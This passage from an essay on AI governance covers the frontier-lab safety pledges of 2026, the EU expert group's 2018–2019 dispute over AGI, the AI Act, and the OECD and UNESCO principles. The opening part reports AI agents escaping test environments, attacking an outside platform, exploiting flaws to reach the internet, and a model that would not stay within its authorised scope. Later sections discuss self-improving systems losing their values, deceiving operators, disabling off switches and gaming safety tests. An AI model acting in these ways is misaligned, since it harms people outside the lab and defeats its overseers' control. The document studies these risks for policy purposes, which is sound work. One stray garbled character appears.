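Anthropic had made a different promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this exception is that a developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Critics could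 respond that the exception applies when the race is close, which is when developers feel most pressure to cut corners.

Neither Anthropic's exception nor OpenAI's clause would require anyone to slow down if the two companies were level. If Anthropic were far ahead, it might pause, and OpenAI might help it.

OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026 because of its own security failures, not because a rival was ahead. In July its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

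OpenAI stopped a longer list of activities in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Teams of agents that OpenAI set to look for further ways out found previously unknown software flaws, which let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported other weaknesses from an earlier review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

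OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company launched its GPT-6.2 models on 17 November, about seven weeks after that report, according to Gupta in *OpenAI's annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*.

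These decisions are decent evidence that OpenAI will accept short delays for safety, but much weaker evidence that it would honour the clause, which could mean giving up the race for good. Not For Private Gain also objected that OpenAI was improvising. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for an update before any model reached the Critical level, but the company placed Astra at that level in cybersecurity without first setting out the safeguards such a model needed. The coalition also gave OpenAI some credit. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, had testified that the committee formally requested two model delays and met no resistance.

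The committee can halt a release, so its independence matters. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), by critics of the restructuring, only two of the foundation's 11 directors do not sit on the company's board. They are Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined in September and whose work the IEEE committee had used in 2016. The foundation's wealth also depends heavily on OpenAI's shares, so helping a rival could reduce the money it has for charity.

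### Calls for everyone to slow down

Employees raised the question of pace in July in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other companies supported the letter.

Dario Amodei followed on 12 September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

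OpenAI began to carry out that promise two months later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. This was the easiest of Amodei's steps because a company can admit evaluators without falling behind its rivals, whereas an agreed pace requires rivals to slow down too.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

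Their main reason for wanting shared rules was competition. They said that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that OpenAI favours a competitive ecosystem over a race with a single winner. This preference is hard to reconcile with the 2018 clause, under which OpenAI would put its resources behind one leading project. It may be a good reason to change the clause, since helping the leader could concentrate power, but OpenAI has not said it wants to.

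OpenAI suggested perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a measure for the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, while one that gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Laboratories can compare scores only if they use the same text and divide it up in the same way. Perplexity can also miss dangerous skills, because a model may learn to break into computer systems in later training without getting better at predicting text.

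Constantin pointed out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". This criticism is too harsh on the demand for proof of safeguards, which could stop a developer even without a fixed limit. But someone other than the developer has to judge that proof, and OpenAI did not say who in 2018 and still has not.

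## The EU Ethics Guidelines of 2018 and 2019

In December 2018, eight months after OpenAI published its Charter, a group of experts advising the European Commission released draft ethics guidelines for AI that included a short section on long-term dangers such as AGI. In the final version of April 2019, the group mentioned AGI in that passage only in a footnote, and added that many people considered AGI unrealistic. The changes to the passage are unusually easy to follow because both versions are public and several people who took part have described the arguments.

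The European Parliament had already softened a similar passage of its own. On 16 February 2017 it passed a non-binding resolution asking the Commission to propose civil-law rules on robotics, chiefly on who pays when a robot causes damage. One recital said that AI "could surpass human intellectual capacity" in the long term. The first draft, by the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux, had said this could happen within a few decades. It had also warned that people who failed to prepare might lose control of what they had made, and with it the ability to ensure their own survival. Parliament removed both the estimate of a few decades and the warning.

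### Fifty-two experts who had to agree

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 and gave it nine months to write the guidelines. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, saw the whole process but had some reason to defend it. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she described a deliberately mixed group of 52 members from 28 countries, including academics, companies, trade unions and consumer organisations. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies, or 26 with industry associations included, which was half the group. They counted only four ethics experts.

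Some members strongly disagreed about AGI. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on extinction and similar risks, noted that its co-founder Jaan Tallinn belonged to the group and that two of its researchers had advised it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, wanted the guidelines to cover long-term risks. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi did not want the guidelines to present these scenarios as risks.

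Under its rules, the group was to decide by consensus and vote only if that failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. Consensus protects members in the minority, but it also gives a determined few more influence than their votes would. Two people out of 52 would rarely change the result of a vote, but if both threaten to leave a group that wants to present a united text, the others have a strong reason to give way.

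### Section 5.5 of the draft

Chapter I of the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, ends with a list of "critical concerns". The first four are identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass as human, citizen scoring, and lethal autonomous weapons. The group warned that its members disagreed about the whole list. It added a second warning to Section 5.5, "Potential longer-term concerns", calling the section "highly controversial" and asking the public for specific comments.

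The section is only a paragraph long, and much of its substance is in four footnotes. The group first said that all current AI was still confined to particular domains and needed skilled people to specify its targets. It then said that looking further ahead raised critical concerns, which were speculative by nature. It gave three examples, all of which still seemed to belong to "the very distant future".

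One concern was artificial consciousness, meaning AI systems that may have subjective experience. The group acknowledged that no theory of consciousness was widely accepted, but warned that conscious machines might suffer in large numbers and might need rights. It noted that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan had said they were trying to build such machines.

Another was the artificial moral agent, a system that makes its own moral judgements and acts on them. For example, a benefits system might stop enforcing a rule because it judged the rule unjust. The group feared that such systems would make it hard to keep responsibility with people and threaten human self-determination.

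The last example was "unsupervised recursively self-improving" AGI, which the group described as AGI that could develop another, potentially more powerful, generation of AGI.

These examples have little to do with one another, since a machine might suffer without being capable of much, and a self-improving AGI could be dangerous without feeling anything. Grouping them probably drew more opposition to the section than a passage on AGI alone would have, because readers who found talk of conscious machines absurd could easily dismiss the rest too.

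### How self-improvement could undo alignment

In its footnote on AGI, the group wrote that even if designers carefully gave a system human values, later generations of the system might not keep them after a complex process of self-improvement. This risk is a reason to want value frameworks that provably survive self-modification, which the US research plan had called for in 2016.

Small errors can accumulate. Suppose each generation has a 99 per cent chance of passing on its designers' values intact, and nobody repairs a failure. The chance that the values survive is about 61 per cent after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰) and about 37 per cent after 100. If the generations are only days apart, people may have no time to notice the errors.

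One reasonable reply is that a system pursuing a goal has a motive to build successors with the same goal, because a successor with a different goal would not help achieve it. A capable system might therefore check its successors more carefully than its designers could, and the 99 per cent could rise with each generation. But this would protect whatever goals the system has, including any its designers gave it by mistake. The system also may not know how to transfer its goals reliably to a machine more complex than itself.

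The word "unsupervised" also matters, because people who examine each generation before it builds the next can catch a mistake before it spreads, if they know how to detect it. The group did not discuss this safeguard. It said its warning did not apply to existing systems or to systems that improve gradually by learning from experience.

### Low probability, high harm

The group did not claim that any of its scenarios was likely. It argued roughly as follows:

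1. From today's perspective, the probability of these scenarios may be very low.
2. In some cases, the harm could be very high.
3. When assessing risks, one has to consider harm as well as probability.
4. So people should keep these scenarios in mind and invest in reducing uncertainty about them.

Step three is the idea behind Asilomar's Principle 21, that effort should match a risk's expected impact. Insurance works in the same way.

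An insurer can work out the probability of a house fire from records of past fires, but the group wrote in a footnote that the probability of "black swans", which are very rare events with a high impact, is "not computable using scientific methods". If that is right, the group had no calculation to support "very low", and nobody can assess the risk of these events by multiplying probability by harm.

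A probability can be based on records or on judgement. There are no records of past superintelligences, but people can still judge how likely one is, as they do with a new kind of war. The group's "very low" can be read as one such judgement among others. The few most-cited AI researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey had put the probability of existential catastrophe at 8 per cent on average, which is not "very low" by any normal standard of safety.

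A better defence is that the group asked for investment in reducing uncertainty. Such research can be worth funding when the probability is unknown, because its purpose is to find out more about that probability.

Suppose a government is considering a safety rule that costs €1 billion and would prevent half of a possible loss of €1 trillion. If the probability of the loss is 1 per cent, the rule saves an expected €5 billion, a net gain of €4 billion. If the probability is one in a million, the rule saves an expected €500,000. Officials think the higher figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, so the rule's expected saving is about €50 million and they should reject it. But a study that settled the question would have a 1 per cent chance of revealing a net gain of €4 billion, so it would be worth paying up to €40 million for.

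Officials can therefore be nearly certain that a danger is negligible and still have good reason to pay for research on it. This holds only if the research can tell the two probabilities apart, which is difficult when nobody has observed the event. The argument also doesn't justify expensive precautions straight away, so the group's modest recommendation suited it well.

Another objection is that the argument would justify studying any imagined catastrophe with a tiny probability and enormous harm, and no government can study them all. A scenario needs something more to deserve attention, such as a plausible mechanism and people working towards the technology. The self-improving AGI scenario met both conditions, because the group described how the system's values might be lost and Smuha noted that research laboratories inside and outside Europe were trying to build AGI. The case for studying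 moral agents was the weakest, because the group explained why they would be a problem but gave no reason to expect anyone to build them.

### More than 500 comments

The European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) drew more than 500 comments before the consultation closed on 1 February 2019. Smuha wrote that many contradicted each other, most blatantly over whether and how the guidelines should mention AGI and artificial moral agents. Commenters were split much as the group itself was, but she did not say how many were on each side.

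One opponent, the European managers' confederation CEC (2019), rejected any acknowledgement that artificial consciousness was possible or that complex machines might have rights. It said this would be contrary to a human-centred approach and to "humanistic, religious and evolutionary worldviews". This objection partly misses the point of the draft, which presented conscious machines as a concern. A conflict with someone's worldview is also not evidence about whether a machine could be conscious. But CEC identified a real tension, because guidelines that put people first offer little help in deciding what people would owe a machine that could suffer.

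The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, complained about the draft's negative tone. It feared that students would avoid careers in AI if the guidelines demonised its developers, and it did not want to encourage "alarmists to delay progress". Smuha reports that others found the draft too optimistic.

### What was left in April 2019

The group presented its final guidelines on 8 April 2019. It kept the heading "Potential longer-term concerns" but changed most of the short paragraph beneath it.

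| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Chapter I, on ethical purpose | A closing list of examples, after the main chapters |
| Scenarios | Main text: artificial consciousness, moral agents, self-improving AGI | Footnote: AGI, artificial consciousness, moral agents, superintelligence, transformative AI |
| Disagreement | A notice that members could not agree | A footnote that many consider the scenarios unrealistic |
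| Loss of alignment through self-improvement | Explained in a footnote | Removed |
| Probability | Possibly very low; not computable for black swans | Uncertain; hard to estimate for black swans |
| What people should do | Keep the concerns in mind and invest in reducing uncertainty | Keep the concerns in mind and assess them regularly |

The footnote lists more scenarios than the draft did, and it names superintelligence, which section 5.5 of the draft had not. But the final text does not explain how any of these scenarios might cause harm. It omits the draft's explanation of how alignment might fail, which was the most useful part of the section for an engineer.

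The final text is better in one respect. The group had previously claimed that the probability of black swans was impossible to compute, but now wrote that people can usually estimate it only with great uncertainty, a claim consistent with assessing the risk.

The remaining duty, "regular assessments", could in principle last longer than a single investment in research, but it is weak because the group did not specify who should carry out the assessments, how often, or what should follow from a bad result. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes seven key requirements and a list of questions that developers can use to check their systems, including whether a system has a "stop button" or another safe way to abort an operation. That question would apply to an AGI as much as to a factory robot, but it does not deal with a system that resists being stopped.

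### Who wanted AGI out

Klöver and Fanta reported that Dignum and Floridi had threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in the document. The journalists also wrote that the section had disappeared completely, leaving only a footnote, but the heading and a paragraph survived.

Floridi had already argued, in a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, that true AI was logically possible but "utterly implausible", because nobody had any idea how to begin building it. If he was right, a warning about AGI did not belong in practical guidelines. The final version of the guidelines seems to have satisfied him. His *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI* called it a clear benchmark for judging whether people develop AI responsibly.

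His argument is stronger against predicting when AGI will arrive than against studying it. Not knowing how to build something is good evidence that it is not imminent, but weaker evidence that it won't be built in the next few decades, particularly in a field where researchers often find that a method works before they understand why. The draft had already placed these scenarios in the very distant future, so the two sides may have disagreed less about how likely AGI was than about whether guidelines for practitioners should discuss unlikely scenarios.

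Smuha's account supports this reading. Most members accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but the group argued until the last hour of its last meeting about whether AGI and artificial moral agents counted as such risks. The final wording reflects this, with a general duty that nearly everyone accepted in the main text and the disputed examples in a footnote.

*The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019) gave an outsider's view of the last stage. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about risks from AI, had commented on the draft in January. Towards the end he worked with Metzinger on some passages for the guidelines, but none made it into the final version. He shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted Metzinger's verdict that the guidelines were a compromise but still the best in the world on the subject, and that their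 substance on long-term risks had been "destroyed".

### Red lines and "ethics washing"

Metzinger's better-known complaint was about a different part of the document. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and proposed several:

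- research on autonomous weapons;
- the scoring of citizens;
- automatic identification of people by their faces;
- AI systems that conceal what they are.

According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pushed to remove the term from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC mainly blamed Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

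Metzinger discussed the red lines and AGI together, and lost both arguments, but the disputes were different. The red lines concerned technology that companies and governments already had or were developing, and a firm that sold facial recognition stood to lose business from them. Few firms had anything to lose in 2018 from a paragraph about AGI. Industry lobbyists reportedly opposed him on the red lines, and two academics opposed him on AGI. Smuha noted that opinions on the group's most controversial points, including AGI, often did not divide by stakeholder group. Although she defended the process and Metzinger attacked it, neither account presents the AGI dispute as industry against everyone else.

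Metzinger also overstated his case when he said that the final guidelines contained no non-negotiable principles. As Smuha pointed out, they describe some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute and not open to trade-offs. They add that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, a system "should not proceed in that form". The guidelines do lack a list of specific non-negotiable prohibited uses. This omission matters because a company can claim to respect human dignity more easily than it can claim not to score citizens.

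He described a broader practice of "ethics washing", in which companies sponsor ethical debates to postpone or prevent binding laws. The timetable gives this charge some support. Klöver and Fanta reported that in November 2018 the group had interrupted its work on recommendations for legislation because it feared the ethics guidelines would be late. Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, benefited from the delay.

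The guidelines may have briefly delayed regulation of industry, but they did not replace a law. In June 2019 the group published recommendations that asked the Commission to consider binding rules on the critical concerns and on AI systems with a significant effect on people's lives. Smuha also replied that the experts could not be blamed for writing voluntary guidelines, because the Commission had expressly asked for them, and that nobody had suspended new legislation in the meantime.

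Several of the proposed red lines are now law in some form. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. It also restricts live facial recognition by police in public places and requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. It exempts military systems, so it does not cover autonomous weapons.

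### The AI Act and loss of control

The AI Act has no rules for AGI by name. The closest equivalent is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It poses a systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it could therefore cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

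The EU AI Act uses a measure of computing power instead of defining when a machine becomes as capable as a person. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of internal values the model learns, multiplied by the number of pieces of text it trains on. A model with 200 billion values and 10 trillion pieces of text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold. A company can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can add smaller models to the category.

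Computing power is an imperfect proxy for danger, since a better training method can produce the same ability with fewer operations. But a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins, so this trigger does not require a forecast about AGI, unlike the one in OpenAI's Charter.

Companies that provide these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A recital, which guides the interpretation of the law but creates no duties, lists risks including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. The recital therefore brings back the concern that the expert group had explained in a footnote in 2018 and then deleted, but without using the words AGI or superintelligence.

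There is little sign that section 5.5 caused this. The Act does cite the 2019 guidelines and their seven requirements, but the Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, and most of the pressure for strict rules came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The recital refers to international work on these risks.

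The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The other three are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and its list of possible sources includes self-improvement, deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

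Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that limit. They also set trigger points for checks during development, much as the IEEE committee had recommended in 2016. Outside evaluators must normally test the models, although a company can skip this if it has searched early and found nobody qualified. Each company sets its own risk limit, so a careless one could set it too high, but it has to justify its choice to the Commission.

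Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign still have to meet the Act's requirements and show the Commission how they do so.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

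The Act is weakest on recursive self-improvement, the greatest worry behind the AGI footnote. It mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, and one recital excludes a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. The Commission expects a company that plans to sell a model to assess its risks during development as well. But recursive self-improvement would probably begin inside a laboratory, and a laboratory that kept a model to itself and used it to design the next one could argue that the duties did not apply.

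## The OECD and UNESCO principles: agreement among governments

While the EU's experts were arguing about AGI, a separate group of more than 50 experts worked on principles for the OECD and left the subject out. Ministers adopted the principles on 22 May 2019, six weeks after the EU guidelines came out. They were the first AI standard agreed among governments, and UNESCO's members adopted a longer one in November 2021. Neither text mentions AGI or superintelligence, but both have general clauses that could apply to such systems. In 2024 the OECD's members added another such clause because of worries about people losing control of AI.

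### Who agreed, and how firmly

AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that all 36 OECD members signed up to the principles, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Governments that adhere to an OECD recommendation make a political commitment, and the others expect them to do their best to carry it out.

The G20, which includes China and India, took up the principles in June 2019. The G20 (2019) "supports" the five principles for people who build, run or use AI systems, but only "takes note of" the five recommendations on governments' own policies. In diplomatic language, taking note of a text means acknowledging it without endorsing it.

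In November 2019, UNESCO's General Conference asked for a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Because of the pandemic, an expert group wrote the first version online in little more than a month, according to the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Government negotiators approved the *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) in June 2021.

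UN News' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021) reported that the final text "explicitly bans" social scoring and mass surveillance. The text says only that AI systems "should" not be used for these purposes, and UNESCO cannot punish a government that ignores it. The United States, home to most of the leading AI laboratories, was not a member of UNESCO at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and has since given notice that it will leave again at the end of 2026.

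### Future systems in the two texts

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) does not use the terms AGI, superintelligence, existential risk, extinction, alignment or self-improvement, or any equivalent phrase. "Long-term" appears twice, once about public investment in research and once about building expertise. The Recommendation acknowledges that future applications of AI "may be hard to foresee", but concludes only that AI needs to be trustworthy and that the public should debate it.

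Their definition of an AI system nonetheless covers any machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect its surroundings. It sets no upper limit on ability, so it could include both a credit-scoring program and a superintelligence.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* does not name AGI, superintelligence or existential risk either. It is meant to help societies deal with the "known and unknown impacts" of AI. It comes closest to the subject in a sentence about how AI systems might, in the long term, challenge people's special sense of experience and agency. The concern in that sentence is human dignity and self-understanding, not survival.

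UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence does not set a fixed definition of AI, because any definition would have to change with the technology. It loosely describes AI systems as those that process information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, which would plainly include an AGI.

UNESCO's members agreed that it should always be possible to trace responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. People may hand over control in limited contexts, but they keep the final responsibility. As a rule, they should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute highlighted this last provision in its summary.

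These provisions suit a hospital deciding whether to let software choose which patients get intensive care. They fit loss of control badly because they were written for cases where people decide to give control away. A system that deceives its operators could take a decision without anyone ceding control to it. The rule on responsibility would still identify a company to blame, which helps with compensation but does not stop the system.

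### The OECD's safety principle and a self-improving system

In the 2019 OECD text, Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, bears most directly on very capable systems. A hypothetical case shows how much the principle covers. A laboratory builds a system called Loom and gives it the goal of designing a better version of itself. Each version takes two days to design the next, and none leaves the laboratory.

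The principle applies to Loom only if Loom counts as an AI system. The first version does, because the laboratory's staff set its objective. The fifth version got its objective from the fourth, so a lawyer could argue that the objective is no longer "human-defined". The better reading is that it still is, because the chain began with an instruction from people. But that argument gets weaker if the goals drift from one version to the next, which is when a safety principle would matter most.

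If the definition covers Loom, the system should be "robust, secure and safe" throughout its lifecycle. The OECD includes design and model building in the lifecycle, so this applies even if Loom is not on the market. The OECD text is broader here than the EU's AI Act, which a laboratory might avoid by keeping a model to itself. The laboratory should also keep records of its data, processes and decisions so that people can later work out why a version behaved as it did, and it should manage risks continuously in every phase.

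Continuous risk management would be hard to achieve. If a proper safety test takes ten days, Loom will have reached its sixth version by the time the laboratory has results for the first. The laboratory could make Loom wait for each test, or build automatic tests into the process. The OECD's *What is AI?*, which draws on people who worked on the definition, discusses a similar problem with systems that adapt after deployment. Later changes can invalidate earlier safety assurances, so a developer would need assurances for every future version, whatever data it encountered. The愛 paper suggests that automated testing could help to some extent. But such tests check only for faults that someone has thought of, and a very capable system might learn to pass them.

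Principle 1.4 would not require the laboratory to stop at any particular version, ask anyone's permission, admit outside testers or tell a government what Loom can do. Nor would it require proof that Loom's goals survive each redesign, which was hoped for in the 2016 US research plan. The laboratory would decide for itself which safety risks are "unreasonable", and its record-keeping need only be "consistent with the state of art". That limit is sensible for ordinary software, but if nobody yet knows how to inspect a system's goals, a laboratory could follow best practice and learn nothing about them.

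A strict reader could reply that the main duty has no such limit. On this reading, Loom should be safe, and a laboratory that cannot tell whether it is safe should not run it. This is a fair reading, but compliance is voluntary and the laboratory would be judging itself.

### Why governments left AGI out

The OECD's history of the drafting does not mention any debate about AGI. Its expert group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. An OECD committee then turned the group's work into a draft recommendation, which it approved in mid-March.

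The best-documented reason for the omission is a preference for technology-neutral drafting, which means writing rules about what systems do without naming particular techniques, so that the rules still apply when the techniques change. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, a 2019 companion book, the experts wanted a description of AI systems that was "technology-neutral and applicable to short- and long-term time horizons". Under this approach, AGI doesn't need a separate clause any more than neural networks do.

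This explains only part of the omission, because a document can name risks without naming technologies. The OECD principles name several, including risks related to privacy, digital security, safety and bias. They could have included loss of human control without mentioning any particular kind of machine.

Doubts about timing probably explain some of the rest. The companion book's chapter on technology deliberately focuses on the short and medium term and sets AGI aside. A box in that chapter, based on a 2017 OECD report, calls AGI hypothetical and repeats experts' advice to be realistic about time scales. It also reports broad agreement that AGI, if it came, would greatly amplify the opportunities and risks of narrow AI. The OECD's staff therefore knew about the subject and had a reason for putting it off, although a staff publication does not prove what governments thought.

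The need for consensus may have discouraged anyone from raising AGI. The EU group's disagreement became public in December 2018, between the OECD group's second and third meetings. Two European Commission officials belonged to the OECD group and could see how much trouble a paragraph on AGI might cause. But this explanation holds only if someone wanted such a paragraph, and the OECD's history does not mention anyone proposing one.

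The OECD's expert group included people who knew about AGI. Among its listed members were Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, and Verity Harding of DeepMind, whose employers were both trying to build it. OpenAI had published its Charter five months before the group's first meeting. Most of the other members came from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and privacy groups, and they had plenty of more immediate problems to discuss. The membership list doesn't record whether anyone asked for the principles to address AGI.

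UNESCO had a further reason, since its Recommendation covers AI ethics only within UNESCO's mandate in education, science, culture and communication. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Recommendation addresses mass surveillance and life-and-death decisions under the same mandate.

The OECD's drafters seem to have considered AGI too distant for a text about current policy, and to have expected the general wording to cover AGI if it arrived. The record leaves unclear whether any government objected to mentioning AGI or was ever asked about it.

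### The 2024 revision

The OECD's members revised the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and the principles themselves on 3 May 2024.

| | 2019 text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| A system's objectives | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" |
| Change after deployment | Not in the definition | Systems vary in how far they adapt |
| Stopping a system | Only a note that operators may decide to retire it | Mechanisms to override, repair or decommission it |
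| Next report to the OECD Council | Within five years, then "regularly" | Within five years, then at least every ten years |

Dropping "human-defined" made sense for language models, which learn objectives from their training data. OECD contributors pointed out that engineers may not know what those objectives are. The change also settles the argument about Loom's fifth version, which would now count as an AI system regardless of who set its goals.

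The clause on stopping a system came out of the debate about loss of control. In its report to ministers, the OECD (2024) cited the risk of humans losing control over AI systems, a main topic at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit six months earlier, and suggested an addition to Principle 1.4. Under the new clause, there should be mechanisms, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or safely decommission systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour".

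This requirement is close to the corrigibility that the IEEE committee wanted in 2016. The clause specifies a result, so an off switch that Loom could disable would not satisfy it. The word "safely" also addresses an engineer's comment to the IEEE that stopping a system abruptly can cause an accident.

The clause is vague about who must act and when. Most of the principles place duties on "AI actors" or "stakeholders", but this one calls for mechanisms without making anyone responsible for providing them. It also gives no guidance on when to use them to stop a system, and "undesired behaviour" could mean anything from a chatbot's bad joke to a system's attempt to copy itself onto another company's servers. The members added labour rights and intellectual property to the list of risks that AI actors should manage, but not loss of control.

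Even so, the revision supports technology-neutral drafting. The members responded to concerns about loss of control within six months of the summit, without agreeing on what AGI is or when it might arrive. They also responded to generative AI without naming it in the principles, by adding "content" to the outputs listed in the definition.

In replies to an OECD questionnaire, several governments wanted regulation as well as the principles, and one thought more work might be needed to find out whether the principles could deal with frontier AI. Most respondents named cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks of advanced systems. This is weak evidence that they dismissed loss of control, because the chart of risks covers only seven respondents, who each picked five risks from a ready-made list.

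The Recommendation has had its clearest legal effect through its definition of an AI system. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the updated version, so wording from a voluntary text now helps determine what binding law covers.

The new reporting timetable is harder to defend. The next report is due by May 2029, and the one after that could come as late as 2039. Metaculus forecasters' median date for general AI falls between those dates.

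### AGI at the OECD and the United Nations

The OECD took up AGI openly in 2023, outside the Recommendation, when it set up an Expert Group on AI Futures. The co-chairs were the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein, a German official who had belonged to the 2018 expert group. In the group's concept note, the OECD (2023) defined AGI as the point where AI could surpass human intelligence in a wide range of activities. This is a higher standard than matching human intelligence, though it may not cover every activity.

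According to the note, experts disagreed about how likely AGI was and when it might come, but broadly agreed that people should plan for it and reduce its risks "well ahead of its development". Four years earlier, the OECD had set the subject aside. The group can only advise, however. Despite the agreement on planning, Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, an account by a research company whose head attended a meeting in November 2024, describes a "notable divide" among policymakers and researchers over the likelihood and urgency of risks from AGI.

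The United Nations has created AI institutions whose mandates do not formally include AGI. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to summarise the evidence every year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. It scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

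The General Assembly's resolution assigns the panel to study AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and limits both bodies to non-military uses. As at the OECD, the wording is general enough that the panel may study AGI but does not have to. Its reports may not prescribe policy. The panel can revise its assessment every year without asking governments to agree on a new text, which is an advantage over a negotiated recommendation.

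*Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, published in 2025, addressed AGI more directly. The panel that published it included Russell and Jaan Tallinn and was convened by the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents with no power over governments. The panel called for a special session of the General Assembly on AGI, a global observatory to track progress towards it, a certification system for safe AGI, and a UN convention. Such an observatory could provide the early warning that Obama had hoped in 2016 to get from benchmarks. The General Assembly's resolution of August 2025 included none of these proposals.

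## The Beijing AI Principles of 2019

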